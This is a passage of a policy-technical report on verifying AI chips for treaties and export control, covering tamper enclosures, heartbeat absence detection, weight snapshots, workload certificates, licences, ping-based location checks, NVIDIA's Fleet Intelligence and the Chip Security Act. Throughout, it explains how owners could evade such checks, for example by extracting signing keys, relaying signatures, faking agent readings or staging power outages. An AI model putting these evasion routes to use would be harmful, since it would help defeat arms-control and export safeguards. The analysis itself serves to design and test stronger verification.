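**Testing.** Most of the published test results come from hardware other than AI accelerators. Immler and colleagues tested covers for circuit boards, and the radio-sensing experiments that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on an open-source flexHEG prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. In 2025, AI chips still had no suitable standards for tamper protection.

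### Combining enclosures with heartbeats

An enclosure can make absence detection more reliable by lengthening the capture time, T_cap. With heartbeats every ten minutes, an attacker who needs five minutes to extract a key can go undetected. If the attacker must first spend two hours getting through an enclosure, the device will miss several heartbeats.

This works only if opening the enclosure takes the device offline. With an ordinary locked box, the owner could spend two hours cutting it open while the accelerator kept sending heartbeats, then disconnect the chip for only the last five minutes, so T_cap would still be five minutes. A tamper response prevents this by erasing the signing key as soon as someone breaks in, which stops the heartbeats.

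Enclosures also provide evidence about periods when no heartbeats are possible. If an accelerator has spent three weeks in a crate, an unbroken seal or a PUF cover that still yields its key is evidence that nobody opened the device. The manufacturer would have to fit the enclosure before shipping, and the enclosure could not reveal anything that happened to the chip before it was fitted.

An enclosure can hinder side-channel attacks, which absence detection misses, by keeping probes away from the chip. Immler and colleagues' design also uses shielding and filtered power lines to reduce the signals that escape.

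Heartbeats in turn make the enclosure more useful, because a missed one can reveal that a tamper response has wiped a chip's secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that investigators follow up on any accelerator that misses one. The verifier would then learn of a possible break-in within one heartbeat interval instead of at the next inspection.

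## Proposals for verifying AI training hardware

An accelerator with a well-protected key can sign statements that a remote verifier has reason to believe. Proposals for treaty verification differ on what the chip should sign and whether a verifier should rely on the chip at all.

### Declared and undeclared training

Baker and colleagues propose requiring every organisation with a large cluster to report confidentially which chips it owns and what it used them for. The verifier would then check four claims.

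| Claim | Example of a violation | What attestation can contribute | Need for a chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared training run happened as described | The owner describes a small model to hide a larger one | Signed records of the code, data and result | None |
| The declared run followed the rules | The training data included forbidden biological sequences | Signed results of tests on the model or data | None |
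| Known clusters did no other large job | A declared cluster trains a secret model at night | Signed records, if the owner cannot leave any out | Every chip in the cluster |
| No hidden cluster exists | A state buys 20,000 chips through front companies | Almost nothing | Every chip in the world |

To detect hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the owners and locations of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction, running whistleblower programmes, and gathering intelligence. The arrangement is about as strong as the weakest of the four checks, because a cheat has to defeat only one.

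### Shavit's weight snapshots

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that covers both declared and undeclared training. It relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model's weights are spread over many accelerators, and the values on each chip change at every training step.

1. At random moments, firmware on the chip pauses its work and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
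2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It stores the hash where only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check each serial number, read the hashes and look for signs that someone has tampered with the logging.
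5. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that would have led to those weights. The verifier tests the transcript, for example by repeating parts of the training.

The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

Attestation can show that a chip runs the logging firmware, but Shavit does not rely on it alone because an owner with unlimited physical access could undermine it. However, most physical attacks damage the chip, and Shavit expects inspectors to find the damage, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

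To catch a forbidden run, inspectors must pick a chip that took part in it and saved a snapshot at the time. If the run uses a share q of the owner's chips for a year, the chance that one inspection succeeds is

q × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

where f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and T_m is the number of days between rounds of inspection. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, the part in brackets is 95 percent.

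In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations occupies about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 of these chips, about 60 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would occupy only ten H100s, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year. The scheme is therefore practical only for detecting large runs.

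Shavit also estimated the inspections needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. With the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, at the same speed per chip, it would require about 470 inspectors.

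These calculations assume a complete list of chips. An owner with 100,000 listed chips and 10,000 hidden ones would use the hidden ones for the forbidden run, and inspecting the listed chips would never reveal it. Shavit proposes that the countries that make advanced chips track them from the factory, which is feasible because few factories can make such chips.

The transcripts are another weak point. Reuel and colleagues report that researchers have found ways to forge proofs of training using little computation, and that the main proposed defence has been tested against only one type of attack at a time. Shavit also had no reliable way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so proposed exempting some chips from logging until researchers find one.

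### The guarantee processor

Shavit's scheme depends on firmware inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne propose using the guarantee processor instead, the second chip inside a flexHEG enclosure. In their "interlock" design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a buffer that this processor can read. The processor checks the data against an agreed rule and signs a certificate if the work complies. The model and data stay private, and the verifier does not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

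A small processor that does only this is easier to examine than an accelerator. Its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets, and each side could scan randomly chosen chips to check that they match. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. To recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, a guarantee processor would need roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power.

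The processor could accept new rules only with signatures from an agreed set of parties, so neither state could change the rules alone. It could also block workloads that the rules forbid.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in verification would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. In April 2025 they were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027, so they looked for parts that someone other than the manufacturer could replace in existing machines. Their strongest candidate is the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to other servers. Traffic between servers already passes through it, and some versions can encrypt data and read an accelerator's memory.

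Ansari notes that putting all enforcement in one processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing every message through it would slow the accelerator. The certificates also depend on the guarantee processor's own signing key, so the design moves the problem of physical tampering to a simpler chip without removing it.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues assess an option that needs no extra processor, in which the accelerators and their CPUs would sign workload certificates, statements that a particular model came from particular code and data. Mithril Security, a software company, has released a limited version of this.

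When loading a job, the owner declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the code and data as the job runs, then signs a certificate. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, is meant to stop the owner from replacing this software with a version that would sign a certificate for any declaration.

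The software has to follow what happens inside the cluster, because checking only the finished files could miss forbidden weights that an owner had encoded in a harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues regard finding deliberately disguised weights and data as an open problem.

An owner could also produce honest certificates and delete the incriminating ones. To guard against this, the chips could count the certificates they sign and store the count where the owner cannot alter it, or the verifier could add up the computing time recorded in the certificates. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its certificates account for 60 million, the owner would have to explain the remaining 12 million, which could run almost 16,700 accelerators all month. Adding up the time works only if the verifier knows how many accelerators the cluster has.

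Someone could also evade verification by connecting unapproved chips to approved ones and using the unapproved chips for unrecorded work. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each approved chip require proof that the others in its cluster run the same software. Occasional later challenges could show that nobody has changed the connection.

Certificates would give the most direct view of what a chip computed, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are strong enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and root of trust. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

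### Licences that a chip must renew

A licence is a signed permission, and an accelerator slows down or stops without one. Licensing is one of the few technical measures that would affect a hidden cluster, because the cluster's chips would soon be of little use unless someone renewed their licences.

Ansari describes two designs. In Offline Licensing, a design from the research organisation RAND, a GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A design by James Petrie puts thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential logic. Each circuit has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and shuts off its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 is probably too few once designers add protection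 against side-channel attacks and voltage tampering.

The political objection to licensing is more serious, since whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's AI industry by withholding them. Baker and colleagues propose a version in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips, so the verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

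Licences resemble SCAPI's expiring group secret, but they would need changes to detect a captured chip. An allowance that falls with use stays the same while the chip sits unused in a laboratory. If a licence lasts 30 days, an owner could keep the chip in the laboratory for 29 days and return it in time to renew. To detect capture, the issuer would have to make licences last well under the capture time and refuse to renew a lapsed licence until someone had inspected the chip.

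### The nearest designs to heartbeats

Petrie and Aarne briefly suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, which is closer to the DARPA attestation protocol than any of these licences or certificates. Their suggestion has no tested protocol behind it. The full argument for absence detection comes from research on embedded devices, and applying it to accelerators is an inference.

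In one version of Shavit's scheme, the chip sends each snapshot's hash to the verifier's server and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it. The snapshots come at random, about once every ten days, so a healthy chip has a 37 percent chance of sending none in any ten-day period. The server could not tell a day-long attack from an ordinary gap between snapshots.

Baker and colleagues propose randomly timed attestation requests that a chip must answer quickly, to stop its owner from loading approved firmware only when a check is due. A verifier could also use these requests to detect a chip's absence if it recorded late answers and kept the longest gap between requests below the capture time. Baker and colleagues warn that such requests may be impossible if the cluster is not connected to outside networks, in which case the verifier would need a machine inside the building.

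Reuel and colleagues mention two methods for a different purpose, showing that a large group of chips is still together in one data centre and that nobody has resold any of them. One is mutual attestation, in which the chips verify one another's identities. If the chips did this more often than once per capture time and reported every failure, they would work much like the embedded devices in US-AID.

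The other method is a timed challenge, a calculation so large that only many chips in one place could finish it before the deadline. It is better at showing that most of a cluster is present than at finding one missing chip. If 10,000 accelerators can finish in 60 seconds, 9,999 will take only 60.006 seconds. A one-minute challenge every ten minutes would also use a tenth of the cluster's time.

### When one owner controls the cluster and its network

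The argument for absence detection has four premises, two of which are easier to satisfy in a data centre than in a network of scattered sensors.

Nobody should be able to forge a heartbeat from an uncaptured device or prepare one in advance. The DARPA protocol relies on clocks for this, but a verifier with a machine in the data centre can send each accelerator a fresh nonce instead. The owner controls the cables and can delay or block messages, but doing so only makes a chip look absent.

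The heartbeat interval must also be shorter than the capture time, T_cap. Suppose the verifier's machine sends a nonce every T_hb seconds and rejects any answer that takes more than w seconds. The attacker's best plan is to remove a chip immediately after it answers. The next answer is due T_hb + w seconds later, so the condition is

T_hb + w < T_cap

If the verifier sends a nonce every minute and allows one second for a reply, any chip away for more than 61 seconds would miss a heartbeat. The verifier uses only its own clock, so differences between the chips' clocks do not matter.

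The premise that capture takes a chip offline for at least T_cap is much less well supported. The published capture times are for simpler devices, and a side-channel attack can leave the chip online. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an attacker can practise in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably. The verifier may therefore never learn that its estimate of T_cap is too high.

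The remaining assumption is that at least one device is not captured. An owner could capture them all, so the verifier has to rely on its own machine as the witness. Someone must guard that machine, which sits in the owner's building and uses the owner's electricity.

An owner who controls the building could also hide an attack by cutting power to the whole cluster for several hours, blaming an electrical fault and opening a few chips in the meantime. Every accelerator would miss its heartbeats, so inspectors could not use the missed heartbeats to identify the opened chips. If the owner had opened ten out of 100,000, inspecting 300 at random would have only a 3 percent chance of finding one of them.

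Ten stolen keys would hide few chips. An owner who had to capture chips one at a time would need 4,030 separate keys to forge reports for the 4,030 H100s in Shavit's example. Spread over a year, those captures would cause about 11 unexplained absences a day. Whether the absences stood out would depend on how many healthy chips dropped offline for ordinary reasons.

### Tamper evidence or no trusted chips

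Ansari similarly concludes that a state with a specialised laboratory can probe or alter individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be too expensive to be plausible. Governance hardware therefore does not have to be tamper-proof. It has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and leave evidence that inspectors can find later if a state tampers with it.

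Ansari's model is the IAEA, whose inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and look for signs of interference, though this does not make theft impossible. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear material gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, while a smuggled chip gives off none.

Ansari considers physical inspection possible now, and basic attestation possible soon with commercial hardware. Attestation that could withstand attacks by a state, proofs of training, and flexHEGs still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely.

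Ansari considers a flaw added during design or manufacture to be the more serious threat from a state. It could affect every chip in a production run without any of them having to go offline, and neither heartbeats nor seals would reveal it.

Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can add a hidden flaw to a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without changing the circuit's layout. Even an electron microscope would have difficulty detecting it. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sees this as a reason to stop trying to build complex chips that rival states both trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

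Cankaya's working paper proposes a system that treats the accelerators as untrusted:

1. Network taps copy the traffic in and out of a group of servers. They send the verifier only hashes of it.
2. The owner stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and recomputes the hashes to make sure that the taps are not leaking anything else.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching traffic to an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
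4. At least three of these computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, separately repeat the AI work that the traffic is supposed to represent. They release a result only if they agree.

Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts that they can inspect, such as glass splitters and one-way links. Cameras, sensors and guards monitor who enters the building, what they touch and whether anyone moves a cable. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware's cost and ideally less than 1 percent.

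Cankaya's proposal to tap cluster traffic avoids waiting years for new accelerators, which is a major advantage if states want an agreement soon. But Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to criticise, and several parts are untested. Training is harder to monitor than inference because accelerators exchange far more data during training. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample its fastest internal links, and Cankaya lists whether such sampling is feasible as an open question. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues consider reconstructing exactly what a cluster computed from such traffic an unsolved problem.

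Despite the dispute over trusted chips, both approaches send inspectors into data centres and need another way to find undeclared clusters. A treaty could use both, since taps would still work if someone had compromised the accelerators' keys, and signed certificates could show details that the taps missed. Baker and colleagues recommend combining independent methods for this reason.

Absence detection may be more useful for Cankaya's taps than for the accelerators. The verifier would notice if a tap stopped sending hashes, so an owner disabling it would also have to forge its output. Because the verifier supplies the tap, it can choose a simple design, test how quickly a laboratory can break into a copy, and use the result to set the heartbeat interval.

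## Location checks as a proof of presence

The presence check closest to wide use on AI accelerators comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them through firms in other countries and ship them to China. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues wrote that there was no way to know where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. Since then, researchers, NVIDIA and the US Congress have taken up a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message.

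### How a reply time limits distance

Delay-based (or ping-based) location verification times the ordinary attestation exchange. A landmark server, a trusted server in a known place, measures how long the chip takes to return the signed nonce and converts that time into a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes t seconds and signing takes at least s seconds, the signer's distance d in kilometres is

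d ≤ 200,000 × (t − s) / 2

If signing takes no time, a reply after 1 millisecond puts the signer within 100 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

Any extra delay only widens the circle. On a busy network, a reply from a chip across the street might take 5 milliseconds, and the server could then conclude only that the signer was within 500 km. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early, so the server can repeat the challenge and rely on the fastest reply. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so if the owner might have a private radio link, the safe limit for a 1-millisecond reply is 150 km.

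Signing can take much longer than the signal's travel time, which is what the server needs to measure. On the Raspberry Pi that Hsu and colleagues tested, a TPM attestation took about half a second. If the server counted all of that as travel time, the circle would have a radius of 50,000 km and cover the whole Earth. The server can subtract a fixed allowance for signing, but this is safe only if nobody can sign faster than that. If it subtracts 5 milliseconds and an attacker with a copied key signs in 1 millisecond, the attacker can be 400 km further away than the server calculates.

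*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several landmarks. Suppose two servers are 500 km apart and each finds that the signer is within 300 km of it. The signer must be where the two circles overlap, an area 100 km wide and about 330 km long. Kohls and Diaz (2022), which the paper cites, instead search for the single most likely location. This gives a more precise answer but a weaker guarantee, because an owner could shift the estimate by delaying replies to some servers and not others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* treats network delays as supporting evidence that is not sufficient alone, and notes that chips near the border of a restricted country may need a more accurate check.

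### What the check locates

Strictly speaking, the check locates the signing key. If the key has never left an intact chip, the chip is in the same place. An owner who smuggles such a chip to Shenzhen can't hide the move with a relay in Singapore, because each challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

An owner who has copied a chip's key can easily hide where the chip is. An ordinary computer in Singapore can sign each challenge within a millisecond while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A location check therefore depends on the same assumption as any other attestation, that the key has not been copied off the chip. Smugglers would have to extract a separate key for every chip they moved, which might cost more than the chips were worth to them, unless they found a flaw that exposed many keys at once.

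The check also can't detect a nearby attack. An owner could disconnect a chip just after its daily check, drive it to a laboratory 30 km away, spend 20 hours extracting the key and return the chip to its rack before the next check. The chip would stay within the 100 km circle throughout and wouldn't miss a check.

### Location checks and heartbeats

Location checks and heartbeats use much the same message, but they differ in what the verifier learns from it.

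| | Location check | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| What an answer proves | The key was within a certain distance of a server | The key was online in a certain interval |
| How often it is needed | Often enough to catch a chip that someone has moved or resold | More often than once per capture time |
| Who receives the answer | A landmark server, on behalf of a regulator or the chip's maker | Other devices, or the verifier's own machine |
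| What silence means | The chip's location is unknown | Someone may have captured the device |

One exchange could serve as both a heartbeat and a location check. If the verifier's machine sends a nonce every minute and waits up to a second for the answer, any valid answer counts as a heartbeat. A one-second limit proves nothing about location, since a signal could travel 100,000 km and return in that time, so the verifier would also have to record how long each answer took. An answer after half a second would show only that the key was present, but one after 1 millisecond would also show that it was nearby.

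A missing reply is harder to interpret in export control than in DARPA, because the owner may have switched the chip off, put it in storage or connected it to a network with no route to the landmark server. A slow reply is also ambiguous. A chip in Hong Kong would normally take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, but a chip in Singapore on a bad connection could take just as long. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but not that it is somewhere else.

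### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares ways of locating chips. It was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether a regulator could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and how easily someone could repeat it.

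One comparison of ways to locate chips found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. Ping-based checks were more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, as well as inventory software, video inspections, and having owners mail chips in for examination. They also cost less than physical inspections and coped better with growing numbers of chips. The comparison recommends using ping-based checks to produce leads for inspectors to investigate in person. This makes sense because a slow or missing reply is a reason to look for a chip but doesn't show where it went.

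CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The benefit would come from those leads and from making smuggling more expensive. But CSET also concludes that location checks have serious shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A round trip over 32 km of fibre takes only 0.32 milliseconds. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent time on an accelerator in Malaysia, and the accelerator would pass every check.

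CSET recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, since a chip may change hands several times. This body could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers. It would let companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones.

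### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), researchers have built a rudimentary prototype of delay-based verification on H100s, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which measures delays to NVIDIA-run servers. Chip makers could add the feature to existing chips with a firmware update.

In December 2025, NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service for monitoring the health of data-centre GPUs. The owner installs a software agent on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to NVIDIA's cloud service almost continuously. Once a day, or whenever the owner asks, it also sends signed measurements from each GPU to NVIDIA's attestation service. The owner sees the results on a dashboard and can download reports that include each machine's downtime.

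EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses these readings and communication delays to determine location. NVIDIA supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but without signed measurements.

Continuous readings and a record of downtime could help detect a missing GPU only if the owner hasn't tampered with the agent. The agent runs on the owner's server, and its source code is public so that customers can check what it collects. An owner who wanted to hide a missing GPU could therefore modify the agent to send invented readings. A signature from the GPU is much harder to fake, but a daily signature would leave an attacker almost 24 hours to work on a chip. To detect captures that take a few hours, NVIDIA would have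 to collect signatures far more often and tell someone other than the owner when one was missing.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA had not said when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused.

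This arrangement is quite different from the one CSET recommends. NVIDIA sells the chips and also operates the service, which customers use to produce evidence about themselves.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of chip tracking. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill's original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

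The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. The deadline is now one year. Exported chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them, and the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three options:

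- inspections of the buyer's facilities
- attestations by the company
- ping-based signals, which a GPU would send when it comes online

A company's attestation is a statement that its chips are where they should be. It need not involve cryptographic evidence from the chips, so the Commerce Department could carry out the law without remote attestation in the technical sense. Rehman also objects to the bill's call for "periodic" inspections, arguing that they need to be random or at very short notice. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand or borrow missing chips back.

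By early December 2026 the Act was not yet law, but it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the Act and two other bills on chip exports. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. It included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed.

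### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said otherwise in private. He said they put nothing in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

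Foster's account relies on one side's memory of private conversations, but NVIDIA's public conduct supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes an earlier NVIDIA statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, NVIDIA announced that it would require such software for some customers.

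The industry's more defensible argument, made by trade associations, is that the technology needed validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. CSET's trial period would avoid this problem. The claim of infeasibility is also hard to defend because the March text would let the Commerce Department choose inspections.

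Google already tracks its own AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Supporters of location checks sometimes cite this, but Google wants to know where its chips are, so its experience is little evidence that tracking would work on chips whose owner wants to hide them.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that the draft bill did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised its TEE, or what the penalty would be for faking the signals. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that adding location features would give attackers new ways into the chips. The draft told the Commerce Department to prevent this.

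Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. But a smuggler could still use the chip on a private network, unless the chip itself enforced the licence, as in the designs Ansari describes.

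## False alarms in large clusters

A verifier cannot distinguish a healthy accelerator that is offline for longer than the capture time from one in an attacker's laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues accepted such false alarms in DARPA because they cared more about avoiding missed attacks. How serious a problem false alarms would be in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators depends on how often chips go offline for ordinary reasons and for how long.

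### Why healthy accelerators go offline

The best recent data come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table below shows the main causes, and its last column is an inference from the nature of each fault.

| Cause | Share of interruptions | Does the accelerator stop answering? |
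|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% | Usually only when someone resets or replaces it |
| Devices on the server's internal (PCIe) connections | 18.0% | Sometimes at once |
| Communication timeouts | 9.0% | Usually not |
| Faulty GPU computation | 7.4% | Usually only when someone resets or replaces it |
| Software bugs | 7.1% | No |
| Server maintenance | 6.2% | Yes |
| Operating system faults | 5.8% | Yes |
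| Reboots | 5.6% | Yes |
| Wrong numerical results | 5.5% | Only when someone removes the server |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% | Yes, if heartbeats use the same route |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also from Meta, provides an older baseline. It reports 466 interruptions, 47 planned and 419 unexpected, over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The counts for each cause of unexpected interruption add up to 419, but one of the percentages is wrong. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, which is 35.3 percent, not the printed 30.1. Correcting this raises the share caused by GPU problems of all kinds from the 58.7 percent given in the text to 64 percent.

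### Interrupted jobs and missing chips

These figures count interrupted jobs, and most interruptions don't make a chip unreachable. Training software usually needs every GPU to work in step, so one faulty server can stop the whole job. The other GPUs wait, but they still have power and can answer a challenge. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. During that time, at most a few servers would fail to respond to a verifier.

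*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months. Only 76 (0.1 percent) involved an unavailable GPU, while 17.3 percent were engineers restarting jobs on purpose to change the code or data. The incidents came from 778,135 jobs of all sizes, many with ordinary software errors, so unavailable GPUs probably account for a larger share of incidents in a large, well-tested training run.

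Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers one cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. In two of them a GPU lost its internal connection to its server, and in two more a whole server became unreachable, so in 24 percent of the failures a GPU or server stopped responding immediately. In Meta's newer data, maintenance, operating system faults, reboots and network faults together make up 23 percent. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since the first is based on only four events.

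Better wiring could prevent some of these absences. Lablup's cluster keeps training, storage and management traffic on physically separate networks, so a heartbeat on the management network would still arrive if a training link failed. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba found that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. If each of 100,000 accelerators had one such link, about two would fail per day. With a second route, heartbeats would still reach the verifier during most of those failures.

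### Absences per day

Scaling each source's rate up to 100,000 accelerators gives the following numbers of interruptions.

| Source | Basis | Interruptions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, measured on 32,000 GPUs | 29 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 47 |
| Lablup | 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | One every 18 minutes, estimated for 100,000 GPUs | 80 |

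The first row assumes eight GPUs per server. The lowest and highest figures come from the same paper, which is puzzling, and the gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain these projections are. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours, or 48 failures a day.

The length of outages matters as much as their number. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) studied Delta, a university system with 1,056 GPUs. Failed servers took an average of 0.88 hours to return to service for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s, and one memory error on an H100 kept its server out of use for 19 hours. These times overstate how long a server can't answer challenges, because they include waiting for other jobs on the server to finish before a reboot, when it can still answer.

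Hardware repairs take longer. *SIGMA* (2025) says that repairs on Microsoft's Azure cloud have traditionally taken several days, with manual hand-offs between teams. *ReviveMoE* (2026) gives IBM's hardware failure rate as 2 to 5 percent per month and says that many cases need the vendor. If that rate is the share of servers that fail, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 8 to 21 such failures a day. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), IBM's staff can replace a server's ordinary memory modules themselves and return it to service fairly quickly, but the vendor handles most other serious failures.

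It is reasonable to assume that 40 of the 12,500 servers go silent each day, either when a fault occurs or when someone resets or repairs them. If 30 return after an average of 2.2 hours and 10 need repairs averaging three days, about 33 servers would be silent at any moment, or 0.26 percent of the cluster. Cui and colleagues report 5,700 lost server-hours on Delta, about 0.2 percent of the total in their study. Delta's outages were shorter and much more frequent than assumed here, so 40 a day could be too low for some clusters.

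With 33 servers always missing, a yes-or-no answer for the whole cluster would always be "no", so the verifier would need a result for each device.

Planned maintenance also causes absences. Rebooting every server once a month to update its software would add more than 400 short absences a day. The owner can announce the reboots in advance and spread them out, and each should take minutes.

### How likely a flagged chip is to have been opened

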